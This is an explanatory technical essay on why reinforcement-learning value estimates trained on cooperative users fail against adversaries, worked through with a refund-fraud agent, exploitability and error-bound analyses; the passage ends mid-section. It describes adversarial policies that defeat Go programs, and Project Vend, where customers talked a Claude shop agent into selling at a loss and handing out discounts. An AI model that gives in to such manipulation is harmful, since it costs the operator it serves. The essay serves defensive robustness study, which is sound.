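# Why value estimates learned from cooperative users fail against adversaries, and how to make them robust

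## What a value estimate is and whose behaviour it assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most agents rely on value estimates, which are their predictions of the total future reward that follows from a situation, or from taking a particular course of action in it.

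When other people are involved, the outcome of an agent's actions depends on what those people do. Agents usually learn from cooperative users, such as customers who want a problem solved, paid testers, or programs that simulate customers. Someone who wants the agent to fail, or who could profit from its mistakes, behaves differently, so the option with the highest value estimate can be the worst one available against that person.

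### A refund agent

An online shop uses a software agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the agent has two options. It can pay at once, or it can check the claim first, for instance by asking the courier for proof of delivery. "Option" here means any course of action, from a single reply to a standing way of handling a case, which is broader than the term's technical meaning in reinforcement learning. The shop's payoffs below are invented for illustration.

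| Option | Honest customer | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Refund on the customer's word | +10 | −100 |
| Check first | +8 | 0 |

An honest customer prefers a quick refund to a slow one, so the quick refund is worth 10 and the slow one 8. A fraudster who faces a check leaves with nothing and costs the shop nothing, but one who gets the money immediately costs the shop far more than one happy customer brings in.

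An agent that has dealt only with honest customers has seen only rewards of 10 and 8. It will refund on the customer's word every time, which is the right policy for those customers.

### Returns, values and the Bellman equation

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning describes in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. For the refund agent, the state might be the conversation so far plus the customer's order history. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The environment's transition probabilities, p(s′, r | s, a), specify how likely each combination of next state and reward is after the agent acts. They may depend only on the current state and action,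 so the state has to contain everything from the past that still affects future states and rewards.

The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counted for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, each further step of delay cuts a reward's weight by a tenth. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

The state value Vπ(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π from then on. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and follows π afterwards. An agent with good estimates of Q can choose the action with the highest estimated value.

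Values of neighbouring states have to fit together, and the Bellman equation states how. In words, the value of a state equals the reward the agent expects on the next step plus the discounted value of the state it expects to land in. In symbols:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γVπ(s′) ]

The first sum averages over what the agent might do, and the second over how the environment might respond. The textbook gives the example of an agent moving at random on a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for bumping into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 and then moves the agent to a square on the bottom edge, where bumps are likely and the value is −1.3. The value of the first square is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward.

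Learning algorithms use the equation as an update rule. They use the current estimate for the next state to revise the estimate for the present state, a step known as a backup. Each estimate therefore depends on other estimates, which depend on what the agent saw happen next.

### The user inside the transition probabilities

In the Bellman equation, the customer's behaviour is part of p and has no symbol of its own. Under the rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. This includes a robot's own motors and, by the same rule, a shop's customers.

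To get the customer back out, write u for what the customer does and μ(u | s, a) for the probability that a customer does it in state s after the agent's action a. Write P for everything else: the payment system, the courier, the accounts. Then

p(s′, r | s, a) = Σᵤ μ(u | s, a) P(s′, r | s, a, u)

The transition probabilities are therefore an average over users, weighted by μ. In the refund case, u can be whether the claim is true, which the agent cannot see when it decides. The mechanics P do not depend on μ, so paying a true claim always yields +10 and paying a false one always yields −100. If every customer in training is honest, then μ(true) = 1 and Q(refund on word) = 1 × 10 + 0 × (−100) = 10, against 8 for checking. If every customer is a fraudster, refunding on word is worth −100 and checking is worth 0. With these payoffs, the ranking flips when just under 2 per cent of claimants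 are fraudsters.

Some papers write an agent's value as a function of both its own policy and the other party's. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023), the other party is an attacker, who tries to lower the value while the agent tries to raise it. The shorter form Vπ omits the other party's policy, which is harmless as long as that policy stays fixed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that an agent's best policy is a best response to the others' policies, and that ordinary single-agent methods suffice if the others are not learning. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a study of algorithmic collusion, notes that treating other players' actions as part of the environment generally goes with assuming that their policies are fixed, and that this affects how the results can be interpreted.

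Fixed behaviour is a fair assumption about people who want a missing parcel replaced, but a poor one about people who make money from refunds and try a new story when the old one stops working. These attackers also have an advantage, because they can make the same substitution and treat the agent as fixed. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, hold a trained agent's policy fixed and fold it into the transition and reward functions that the attacker faces. This leaves a one-player problem, which the attacker can solve with standard reinforcement learning and no knowledge of the agent's inner workings. Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed agent is realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

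More data does not remove the dependence on μ. The simplest way to estimate a state's value is to average the returns that followed each visit to it. As visits accumulate, this average converges to the state's value for the people who made those visits. A million honest refund requests therefore give a very precise estimate of the 10 but no information about the −100.

### Where value estimates sit in present systems

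In actor-critic reinforcement learning, one neural network (the actor) holds the policy and a second (the critic) estimates values. Training makes an action more likely when its result is better than the critic estimated. Programs that play Go have a value network, which rates a board position by the expected result of the game.

Language-model agents, in which a large language model takes actions through software tools, have less exact equivalents of a value estimate. Developers often train the underlying model against a reward model, a network fitted to human judgements of which of two responses is better. A reward model predicts reward rather than return, but the two are the same when the response ends the episode. The population behind its scores is the raters and whoever wrote the prompts they rated.

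An agent can also use an evaluator while it works. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes one for agents that operate websites. The language model proposes up to five next actions, and the search program tries them on the site. A separately prompted model uses the task instruction and the screenshots so far to score each state from 0 to 1, a number meant to estimate the expected reward. The search continues from the most promising state, backtracks when a branch looks poor, and stops when a score passes a threshold or after 20 states. On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on replicas of shopping, classifieds and forum sites, the search raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o from 18.9 to 26.4 per cent.

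The sites in that set-up are deterministic, so the same click always leads to the same page and there is no other party who could cooperate or act adversarially. The evaluator is a prompted general-purpose model, so its scores don't come from any identifiable body of experience with users. If it were used to score a refund conversation, its scores would still imply something about how customers behave, but there would be no training log to show what that was.

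The agent, or the algorithm training it, uses all of these estimates to choose between actions. An operator uses a different kind of estimate, such as a success rate on a benchmark, to decide whether to deploy the agent and how much money to let it pay out. This estimate describes the whole policy, and the agent never uses it, but it depends on the user population in the same way.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much an agent's success rate depends on whether the customer is a person or a simulation. They used τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer-service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer, and had 451 people play the customer on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose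 simulated customers, succeeding in up to 77.8 per cent of conversations. Because the agent and tasks were the same, the gap of up to 14 points came from the customers. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite (GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, people in 15 per cent), tended to volunteer their details early, and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake.

The exact figures should be treated with some caution. The participants were crowd workers acting out a written role, and the human comparison covers one agent model with three conversations per task. A conversation counted as successful if the final database matched an expected state, but people judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this test to have been successful. Four simulators built to imitate users gave success rates below the human figure, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble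 following the role instructions rather than to greater realism. A success rate still depends on both the agent and the user population. There is also no single human population to calibrate against. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulated users were particularly poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with the disparity growing with age.

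### Benign, non-cooperative and adversarial users

The benign population is the users or opponents who supplied the training experience and were not trying to exploit the agent. Most are easy to deal with, but some may be difficult.

A non-cooperative user makes the agent's job harder but has an honest goal, which is to get the task done. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, drew on marketing research and real chat logs to define four such behaviours. Users ask for services the agent cannot provide, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection. They drift into small talk and complain when the agent ignores it. They lose patience after delays or failures and turn abusive. They send fragments such as "Book train, 2". Shim and colleagues keep these users honest by requiring that each one eventually convey everything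 the agent needs to complete the task, and they regenerate any conversation that breaks this rule.

An adversary chooses its behaviour to make the agent do badly, or to gain at the agent's expense. Gleave and colleagues study the pure case, two-player games in which one side's win is the other's loss. Their adversary can only make ordinary moves in the game and cannot tamper with the agent's inputs or code. The refund fraudster is a milder case in one respect, because the fraudster wants money and doesn't care whether the shop loses, but the effect on the shop's accounts is nearly the same.

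A customer's manner is separate from their goal. A customer who swears at the agent may be owed the full amount they claim, and a competent fraudster has good reason to be brief, pleasant and well organised, like the customers for whom paying on trust worked best. Becoming robust to rudeness therefore does not make an agent robust to fraud.

### Two ways the adversary departs from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations or behaviour seen in training and those met in use. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes its symptom in reinforcement learning as a fall in expected returns. The paper tests two examples separately, altered screen images in Atari games and the replacement of teammates in cooperative tasks. An adversary who can only talk to the agent, or play against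 it, also produces two shifts, which call for different remedies.

One is a shift in states. The adversary steers the agent into situations that benign users rarely or never create, such as a claim spread over three orders with a change of address in the middle. The training data cover these situations poorly, so the agent's value estimates for them are guesses extrapolated from other situations. If only the states shift, the correct values stay the same, but the agent never learned them.

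Gleave and colleagues give an example with simulated humanoid robots, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary trained blocker stops the runner in 47 per cent of games. An adversarial blocker, which falls to the ground in a contorted heap and never stands up, wins 86 per cent. When they replaced the runner's view of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical one, the runner won 99 per cent of its games against the same adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through its effect on the runner's observations, with hardly any physical obstruction. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won 30 to 50 per cent of games in a penalty shoot-out but less than 1 per cent of the running and sumo games, so strange behaviour alone does not explain the adversary's success. In most of these games, the harm came from a search for the particular situations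 that the runner or wrestler handled badly.

The other is a shift in behaviour within familiar states, where the adversary does nothing that looks unusual to the agent. The fraudster writes that the parcel never arrived, in the same words that thousands of honest customers have used, so the agent is in a state it knows well. Only μ has changed, which lowers the correct value of paying on trust from +10 to −100. Better coverage of the state does not help, because the benign data already covers it. The agent needs experience of what dishonest people do in that state, or some assumption about it that does not come from the benign data.

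An experienced fraudster can open with a routine but false complaint, then make an odd request once the agent has accepted the story. The transcript would show that the request was odd, but not that the complaint was false.

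## Why a high average can hide a bad option

A shop that serves both honest customers and fraudsters earns an average over the two groups. Write ε for the adversary share, the fraction of interactions that are with adversaries. An option's value is then

value = (1 − ε) × benign value + ε × adversarial value

An option's benign value is what it earns with the benign population, and its adversarial value is what it earns against an adversary. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) uses the same weighted sum for a poker opponent who plays a known strategy in some hands and an unknown one in the others.

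When a fraction ε of customers are fraudsters, the refund agent earns an average of 10 − 110ε by trusting the customer's word and 8 − 8ε by checking it. If 1 per cent are fraudsters, trusting averages 8.9 and checking 7.92. An option that earned exactly 8.9 from every customer would have the same average as trusting, so an agent that stores only the average cannot tell the two apart.

Trusting and checking have the same average score when the share of fraudsters, ε, is 2/102, or about 1.96 per cent. Trusting scores 2 more than checking with an honest customer and 100 less with a fraudster, and the 102 is the sum of these differences. If 10 per cent of customers are fraudsters, trusting averages −1 and checking averages 7.2.

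A shop near the break-even point may see nothing wrong in its recent records. If 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, checking is already the better option, but about 13 per cent of batches of 100 claims will contain no fraud.

Real fraud rates can be well above 2 per cent. *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), by the National Retail Federation, a US trade body, and the returns company Happy Returns, puts fraud at 9 per cent of all returns. At that rate, trusting would earn 0.1 per claim and checking would earn 7.28. Fox News reports that retailers often issue refunds before anyone inspects the item, which is close to refunding on the customer's word. The comparison is loose because the payoffs here are imaginary and the 9 per cent covers returned goods rather than missing parcels. Happy Returns also offers in-person checks of returned items, so it benefits if fraud looks common.

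### How an exploitable option attracts adversaries

The share of adversaries depends on which option the agent uses. For example, a shop that gives refunds without asking for proof attracts people who want free money, and they tell others what to write in their requests.

Something similar happened on a small scale when Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a modified version of Claude in charge of a lunchroom shop. Employees goaded it into selling goods, including tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Customers also talked the model into issuing discount codes, and Anthropic reports that many other people then used those discounts to lower prices the model had already quoted them. Because the customers were mostly Anthropic's own staff, the episode shows that a trick can spread, but not how fast it would spread in a real shop.

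Suppose the share starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every week for as long as the agent keeps trusting.

| Weeks since the start | Adversary share | Trusting | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9.89 | 7.99 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 9.78 | 7.98 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 9.56 | 7.97 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.12 | 7.94 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 8.24 | 7.87 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 6.48 | 7.74 |
| 6 | 6.4% | 2.96 | 7.49 |
| 7 | 12.8% | −4.08 | 6.98 |

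The share passes break-even during the fifth week, but an agent that averages all its past experience will react later. Suppose it handles an equal batch of claims at each point in the table, always pays, and finds out at once which claims were false. After the week 6 batch, its average for trusting is still 8.00, equal to the 8 it originally learned for checking, even though that batch earned only 2.96 per claim. Real shops take longer to discover fraud, and they miss some of it entirely.

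Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of data that change in response to a model. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default, for example, charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In place of a fixed data distribution, they write D(θ) for the distribution that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss ℓ on that distribution:

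PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with the data Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. The two can differ, and a stable model may not exist. In the refund case, suppose that trusting raises the fraud share to 10 per cent and checking lowers it to 0.1 per cent. Checking then looks better on data collected while trusting (7.2 per claim against −1), but trusting looks better on data collected while checking (9.89 against 7.99). A shop that retrains on its latest data will switch back and forth forever, though always checking would earn it 7.99 per claim. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1.

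They also prove that retraining converges under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning its slope never changes abruptly, and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere. The population must also respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If β measures the smoothness, γ the curvature, and s how far the data shift per unit of change in the model, retraining converges when s < γ/β. If any of these conditions is not met, retraining can fail to converge. An agent that switches abruptly between two options violates the condition on s, because a tiny change in its estimates can flip its policy and bring in a different population.

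Convergence does not guarantee a good result either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which s is between γ/(2β) and γ/β and retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a modified retraining method that prevents large jumps between successive models. This may keep the shop from changing its policy abruptly, but it can still settle on a bad one.

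In *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2023) let the adversary share in the mixture formula vary. In one of their examples, people are less likely to fake their data the further the fake has to be from the truth. The model in use determines how large a fake people need, so it also determines the adversary share. By the same logic, checking saves the shop 100 on each fraudster who turns up and also makes fraudsters less likely to turn up.

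### Why people respond to a rule

Performative prediction assumes that the behaviour of the people in the data changes smoothly with the model, and it leaves out their individual motives, according to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025). Strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues show to be a special case of performative prediction, models those motives directly.

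*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and may alter their data at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant will make a change that turns rejection into acceptance whenever it costs less than 2. The paper's opening example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books. Similarly, someone making a false refund claim only has to type a sentence if the agent trusts them, but has to forge evidence if the agent checks.

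Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 user comments from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change the number of words in a comment but would lose money by removing a link. A classifier that anticipated these changes did better than a standard one, even when there was little gaming and when the assumptions about costs were partly wrong. They calculated the spammers' responses from a cost model, so the experiment does not show how real spammers would react.

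Keeping a decision rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a rule can leak, and that outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who estimate a hidden classifier from data they can observe. A refund agent answers anyone who writes to it, so fraudsters can collect this data by filing claims.

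### An opponent who moves second

An average treats the customer's behaviour as a random draw from μ, but an adversary picks its behaviour after the agent's policy is in place. Game theorists call a contest with this order of moves a Stackelberg game, and they call the behaviour that does best against a fixed policy a best response. If the adversary's gain is the agent's loss, the best response is the behaviour that minimises the agent's value. The relevant figure for an option a is therefore its worst-case value:

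worst-case value of a = min over b in B of value(a, b)

Here B is the set of behaviours the other party could use. Against a fraudster who only wants money, the shop may earn more than this minimum but cannot earn less.

Whether phrasings are drawn at random or chosen by an adversary matters most for rare weaknesses. Suppose the agent normally checks claims, but one phrasing in 10,000 makes it skip the check and pay. If fraudsters picked phrasings at random, the weakness would cost the shop an average of 0.01 per fraudulent claim. But a fraudster who finds the phrasing will use it every time, costing the shop 100 per claim. The payoff of 0 for checking a fraudster's claim assumes that fraudsters give up when the agent asks for proof. If a fraudster can forge the proof or talk the agent out of asking, the worst-case value of checking falls to −100 as well.

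The order of moves also affects how a shop should compare options in hindsight. Some fraudsters leave when they meet an agent that checks claims, but would have stayed for one that trusted them. If the shop's agent was checking last month, replaying that month's claims through the trusting policy would leave out these fraudsters and overstate the policy's earnings. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) avoids this mistake by using Stackelberg regret, which compares a learner's loss with the loss of the best fixed rule, taking into account how people would have responded to that rule.

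Exploitability compares a policy's worst case with perfect play. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, let v be the value of the game, the average payoff that a perfect player can guarantee. If u(π, b) is the agent's expected payoff when it follows policy π and the opponent plays b, then

exploitability(π) = v − min over b of u(π, b)

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 because the opponent can always play paper, while choosing at random has an exploitability of 0. But against someone who always plays scissors, rock wins every round and random play only breaks even on average. In the refund case, if we take the payoffs as given and treat the customer as an opponent, checking guarantees 0 and trusting can lose 100, so trusting has an exploitability of 100.

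*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that covers games with any number of players. It averages how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. The average is zero exactly when no player can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Computing exploitability exactly takes a lot of processor time. Two-player limit Texas hold'em poker has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, and visiting them all would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found shortcuts that reduced the work to 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. Go is far too large for an exact calculation, even with these shortcuts. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues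 (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an opponent to find an approximate best response. The opponent's gain above the value of the game is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might gain more.

### The case for the average

When fraud is rare, planning for the worst case is costly. If 0.1 per cent of claims are fraudulent, 10,000 claims contain about ten frauds, which would cost a trusting shop 1,000. Checking every claim prevents that loss but costs about 20,000 in slower service to honest customers.

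Honest people may have to make an extra effort that the operator's figures leave out. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a test that qualified people pass with a score of 50 or more. When people can inflate their scores, a pass mark of 52 restores perfect accuracy. But a qualified person who would have scored 51 must now do extra work to pass, which the accuracy figure does not count.

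Competition results also suggest that it is not always worth giving up winnings to be less exploitable. In a 2011 study, Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The least exploitable program could lose 135 thousandths of a big blind per game to a perfect adversary. A program called PULPO could lose 399, but it won the event that rewarded total winnings against the other entrants. Johanson and colleagues add that an adversary who did not know the complete strategy of the least exploitable program would be unlikely to win even 135 from it.

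### The case for the worst case

PULPO's result depended on who else was playing. In 2007, Johanson and colleagues tuned a separate strategy to beat each of seven poker programs. The strategy tuned against A60, a weak program, won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand from it but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the seven other opponents in the test. A program close to a Nash equilibrium won only 93 from A60 but didn't lose to any opponent. None of these opponents had been tuned to exploit the A60 strategy, so changing the opponent was enough to make it lose.

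An adversary who studies a fixed policy can repeat a success. One person who files 50 false claims wipes out the profit on 500 honest ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Human experts then learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently. KataGo's high average strength did not protect it, even though every opponent it trained against was trying to win.

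If losses have no upper limit, no share of adversaries is small enough to ignore. In the refund example, raising the loss from 100 to 10,000 lowers the break-even share to about 0.02 per cent. A shop would need about 15,000 consecutive honest claims to be 95 per cent confident that its share of adversaries was below that, and that evidence would no longer apply once people learned that the agent paid.

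An average also offsets early losses with later gains, which may never arrive. A shop with 1,000 in reserve fails if ten frauds use it up on the first morning, whatever the next thousand customers would have brought in. Other harms, such as an agent giving a customer's address to a stalker, cannot be offset by any amount of later profit.

### Facts that decide between them

Which option to start with depends on how quickly the operator can respond to fraud. With the adversary shares in the weekly table and a batch of 1,000 claims at each of the eight points, checking from the start earns 61,960 in total and trusting throughout earns 51,950. Trusting for the first five batches and checking the remaining three earns 68,798, which beats both. Even switching after the seventh batch earns 63,006, still more than checking from the start. A shop that learns of fraud within days can therefore start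 with the option with the higher average, as long as it can survive the early losses. A shop that waits two months for banks to report disputed payments would do better to check from the start.

To be useful, the worst case must also differ between the options. If a fraudster can forge the courier's evidence, trusting and checking both have a worst-case value of −100, so a minimax rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, ranks them equally. The shop then has to compare their average values, which requires estimating how many fraudsters can produce a convincing forgery.

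One compromise between the average and the worst case is conditional value at risk, which averages over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling computed poker strategies by assuming that the opponent plays a known strategy in a share p of hands and responds as harmfully as possible in the rest, so 1 − p corresponds to the adversary share. They prove that each resulting strategy does best against the known opponent among all strategies that are no more exploitable than it is. Limiting exploitability to about 100 cut the winnings against A60 from 2,170 to 582, but raised the average over all eight opponents from −142 to 78, compared with 56 for the program close to equilibrium. Against two other programs, they found that giving up a small amount of winnings could greatly reduce exploitability.

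The operator can also change the payoffs. The shop could let the agent trust customers only on cheap orders, where a fraud costs 20 instead of 100. If honest customers still value speed as much, the break-even share rises from 1.96 to 9.1 per cent. The shop can then pay small claims at once and check large ones.

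## How the error spreads through a learned value function

In the refund examples so far, the agent makes one decision and receives the payoff immediately. A real conversation takes several turns, and the agent has to judge early turns by what it expects to happen later. It learns to do this through backups, so a wrong estimate near the end of a conversation makes the earlier estimates wrong too.

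Discounting shrinks the error at each step back from the bad state. Averaging shrinks it much further if few conversations reach that state, but an adversary can undo this by going there every time.

### A bad estimate in a rare state

Suppose a refund conversation has three stages: the customer opens the chat, names the order and describes the claim. The discount factor is 0.9, and no reward arrives before the claim. The agent correctly values an ordinary claim at 8. About one benign conversation in 1,000 leads to a claim that covers three orders and includes a change of address partway through. The agent has seen very few of these claims and also values them at 8. It tends to refund one of the orders twice, so the correct value is −42 and the estimate is 50 too high.

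One step earlier, the error is 0.9 × 50 = 45 for a conversation that is certain to reach the three-order claim. At the start it is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Only one benign conversation in 1,000 reaches that claim, so the average error at the start is about 0.04. The agent values a new chat at 6.48 instead of the correct 6.44, a difference an operator would be unlikely to notice.

An adversary who has found the weakness makes a three-order claim in every chat. A new chat is then worth −34.02, but the agent still values it at 6.48, so the error is the full 40.5. The agent also has no reason to steer the conversation elsewhere, because it rates the three-order claim as highly as any other claim.

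### An estimate that fits the data perfectly

Now suppose a customer makes the ordinary claim that a parcel never arrived, and the agent pays without checking. Every customer in training was honest, so the agent values this state at +10, which matches the training data exactly. A new chat comes two steps earlier, so its value is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. With a fraudster, the claim state is worth −100 and the new chat −81, so the agent's estimate for the new chat is wrong by 0.81 × 110 = 89.1.

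| Example | Agent's estimate at the start | Correct value, benign customers | Correct value, adversary | Error with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-order claim | 6.48 | 6.44 | −34.02 | 40.5 |
| False claim of a missing parcel | 8.10 | 8.10 | −81.00 | 89.1 |

More data from honest customers would correct only the three-order estimate.

### What a small training loss leaves out

During training, the correct values are unknown, so the agent compares each estimate with the reward that followed plus its own estimate for the next state. The difference is the Bellman residual, and the training loss is the average of its square. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that on a chain of states with no randomness, no discounting and a known final value, the error at any state equals the sum of the residuals from there to the end. With discounting, residuals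 further from the state count for less.

The three-order claim has a residual of 50, but it accounts for only one visit in 1,000, so it adds just 2.5 to the mean squared residual for that stage. For the missing parcel, every residual in the training data is zero. The residual of 110 appears only when a fraudster makes the claim, so the training loss can be zero even when the error is 89.1.

Small residuals can also add up over a long task. Xu and colleagues model them as random, with an average of zero and little correlation between steps. The typical error in the value estimate at the first step then grows with the square root of the number of steps, because positive and negative residuals partly cancel. With 100 steps and residuals of typical size 1, the error is about 10, but it would be 100 if all the residuals had the same sign. An adversary who can influence the route will look for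 one on which the agent is too optimistic at every step, so that the residuals add up without cancelling.

Experiments show that errors can build up even with good data. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested a standard algorithm that backs up values one step at a time on a combination lock, a row of 512 states. The task had no adversary, and the data covered all the states uniformly. The algorithm's value estimates still had large errors, and tuning its hyperparameters did not solve the problem.

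One way to reduce the build-up is to use several recorded rewards before relying on an estimate. Backing up h steps at a time changes the factor by which errors accumulate from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ), according to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026). At γ = 0.9 and h = 5, that is a fall from 10 to about 2.4. The cost is that the recorded actions may be worse than those the agent would now choose. Xu and colleagues put both effects into one approximate formula for n-step backups:

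(error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

Here L is the training loss and A is how much worse the recorded actions are on average than the agent's own. With H = 100, L = 1 and A = 0.1, the error is 10 for one-step backups, 8.7 for two-step backups and 9.5 for ten-step backups. The best length depends on the data, so at each recorded action the method continues the backup only if the agent's value estimate for that action is at least as high as its estimate for the best of several alternatives drawn from a model of the recorded behaviour.

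*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) penalises value estimates that fall below what a recorded sequence of actions earned, because the best policy would, in expectation, earn at least that much. This corrects estimates that are too low for the people in the data. With fraudsters that lower limit no longer holds, but a log full of honest refunds would still keep the estimated value of paying on trust near 10.

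### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how far values can be off when the agent's picture of its environment is wrong. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, in work on exploration. The version here is the one that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use as their starting point. It compares one policy in two Markov decision processes that have the same states, actions and discount factor. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state, the expected rewards differ by at most δ_R. The next-state probabilities differ by at most δ_P, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. Then, for every policy and every state s,

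|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ δ_R/(1 − γ) + γδ_P/(2(1 − γ)²)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. A reward error adds up to δ_R to the value error on each of those steps. A transition error puts up to δ_P/2 of the probability on the wrong states at each step, and each wrong state can change the value by as much as all the reward the agent would have received from then on. The transition term therefore grows with the square of the effective horizon. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives this term as γδ_P V_max/(2(1 − γ)) for rewards up to R_max, where V_max = R_max/(1 − γ).

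For a shop, the reward term covers frauds whose effects end with the claim, and the transition term covers frauds with lasting consequences. Suppose the agent handles one claim per step, always pays, and learned only from honest customers. One per cent of claims are now false, and γ is 0.9. Payoffs run from −100 to 10, so an error of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale equals 110 in payoff. If each fraud costs 110 more than an honest claim and changes nothing afterwards, δ_R is 0.01 and the bound is 0.1 × 110 = 11. The actual error is also 11, because the agent expects 10 per claim but gets 8.9 on average, a shortfall of 1.1 over an effective horizon of ten claims. If a fraud can also affect later steps, for example by leading a payment company to close the shop's account, δ_P can be as high as 0.02, and the transition term alone allows an error of 99.

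The classic bound becomes useless when the change is large or the horizon is long. If every customer turns into a fraudster, δ_P can reach 2, and at γ = 0.9 the second term is 90 on a scale where no value exceeds 10. Lobel and Parr traced this to the standard proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They followed the overlap between the two distributions instead. The overlap after t steps is at least (1 − δ_P/2)ᵗ, which leads to a bound that no one can improve under the same conditions:

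|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − δ_R)/(1 − γ(1 − δ_P/2))

If every customer is a fraudster and the current step has no reward error, this gives a loss of 9 out of a highest possible value of 10, because only the first reward is safe. With a 1 per cent adversary share, the loss is 0.83 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. The classic figures for these two cases are 0.9 and 99. Over a long horizon, a 1 per cent chance per step of a permanent loss can take away about half of the highest possible value.

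Lobel and Parr also show that an agent following the best policy for its mistaken model does worse than the best policy for the real environment by at most twice the bound. This guarantee is more useful for the false claim because it covers a change in how customers behave. However, it requires the operator to know how large that change could be, which the operator cannot learn from honest transcripts.

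### Errors in repeated backups

An agent with many states cannot store a separate value for each one. It fits a function, often a neural network, to the backed-up values and then repeats the process. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, gives the standard bound for this procedure. If the fit is wrong by at most δ in every state in every round, the resulting policy eventually falls short of the best policy by at most

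2γδ/(1 − γ)²

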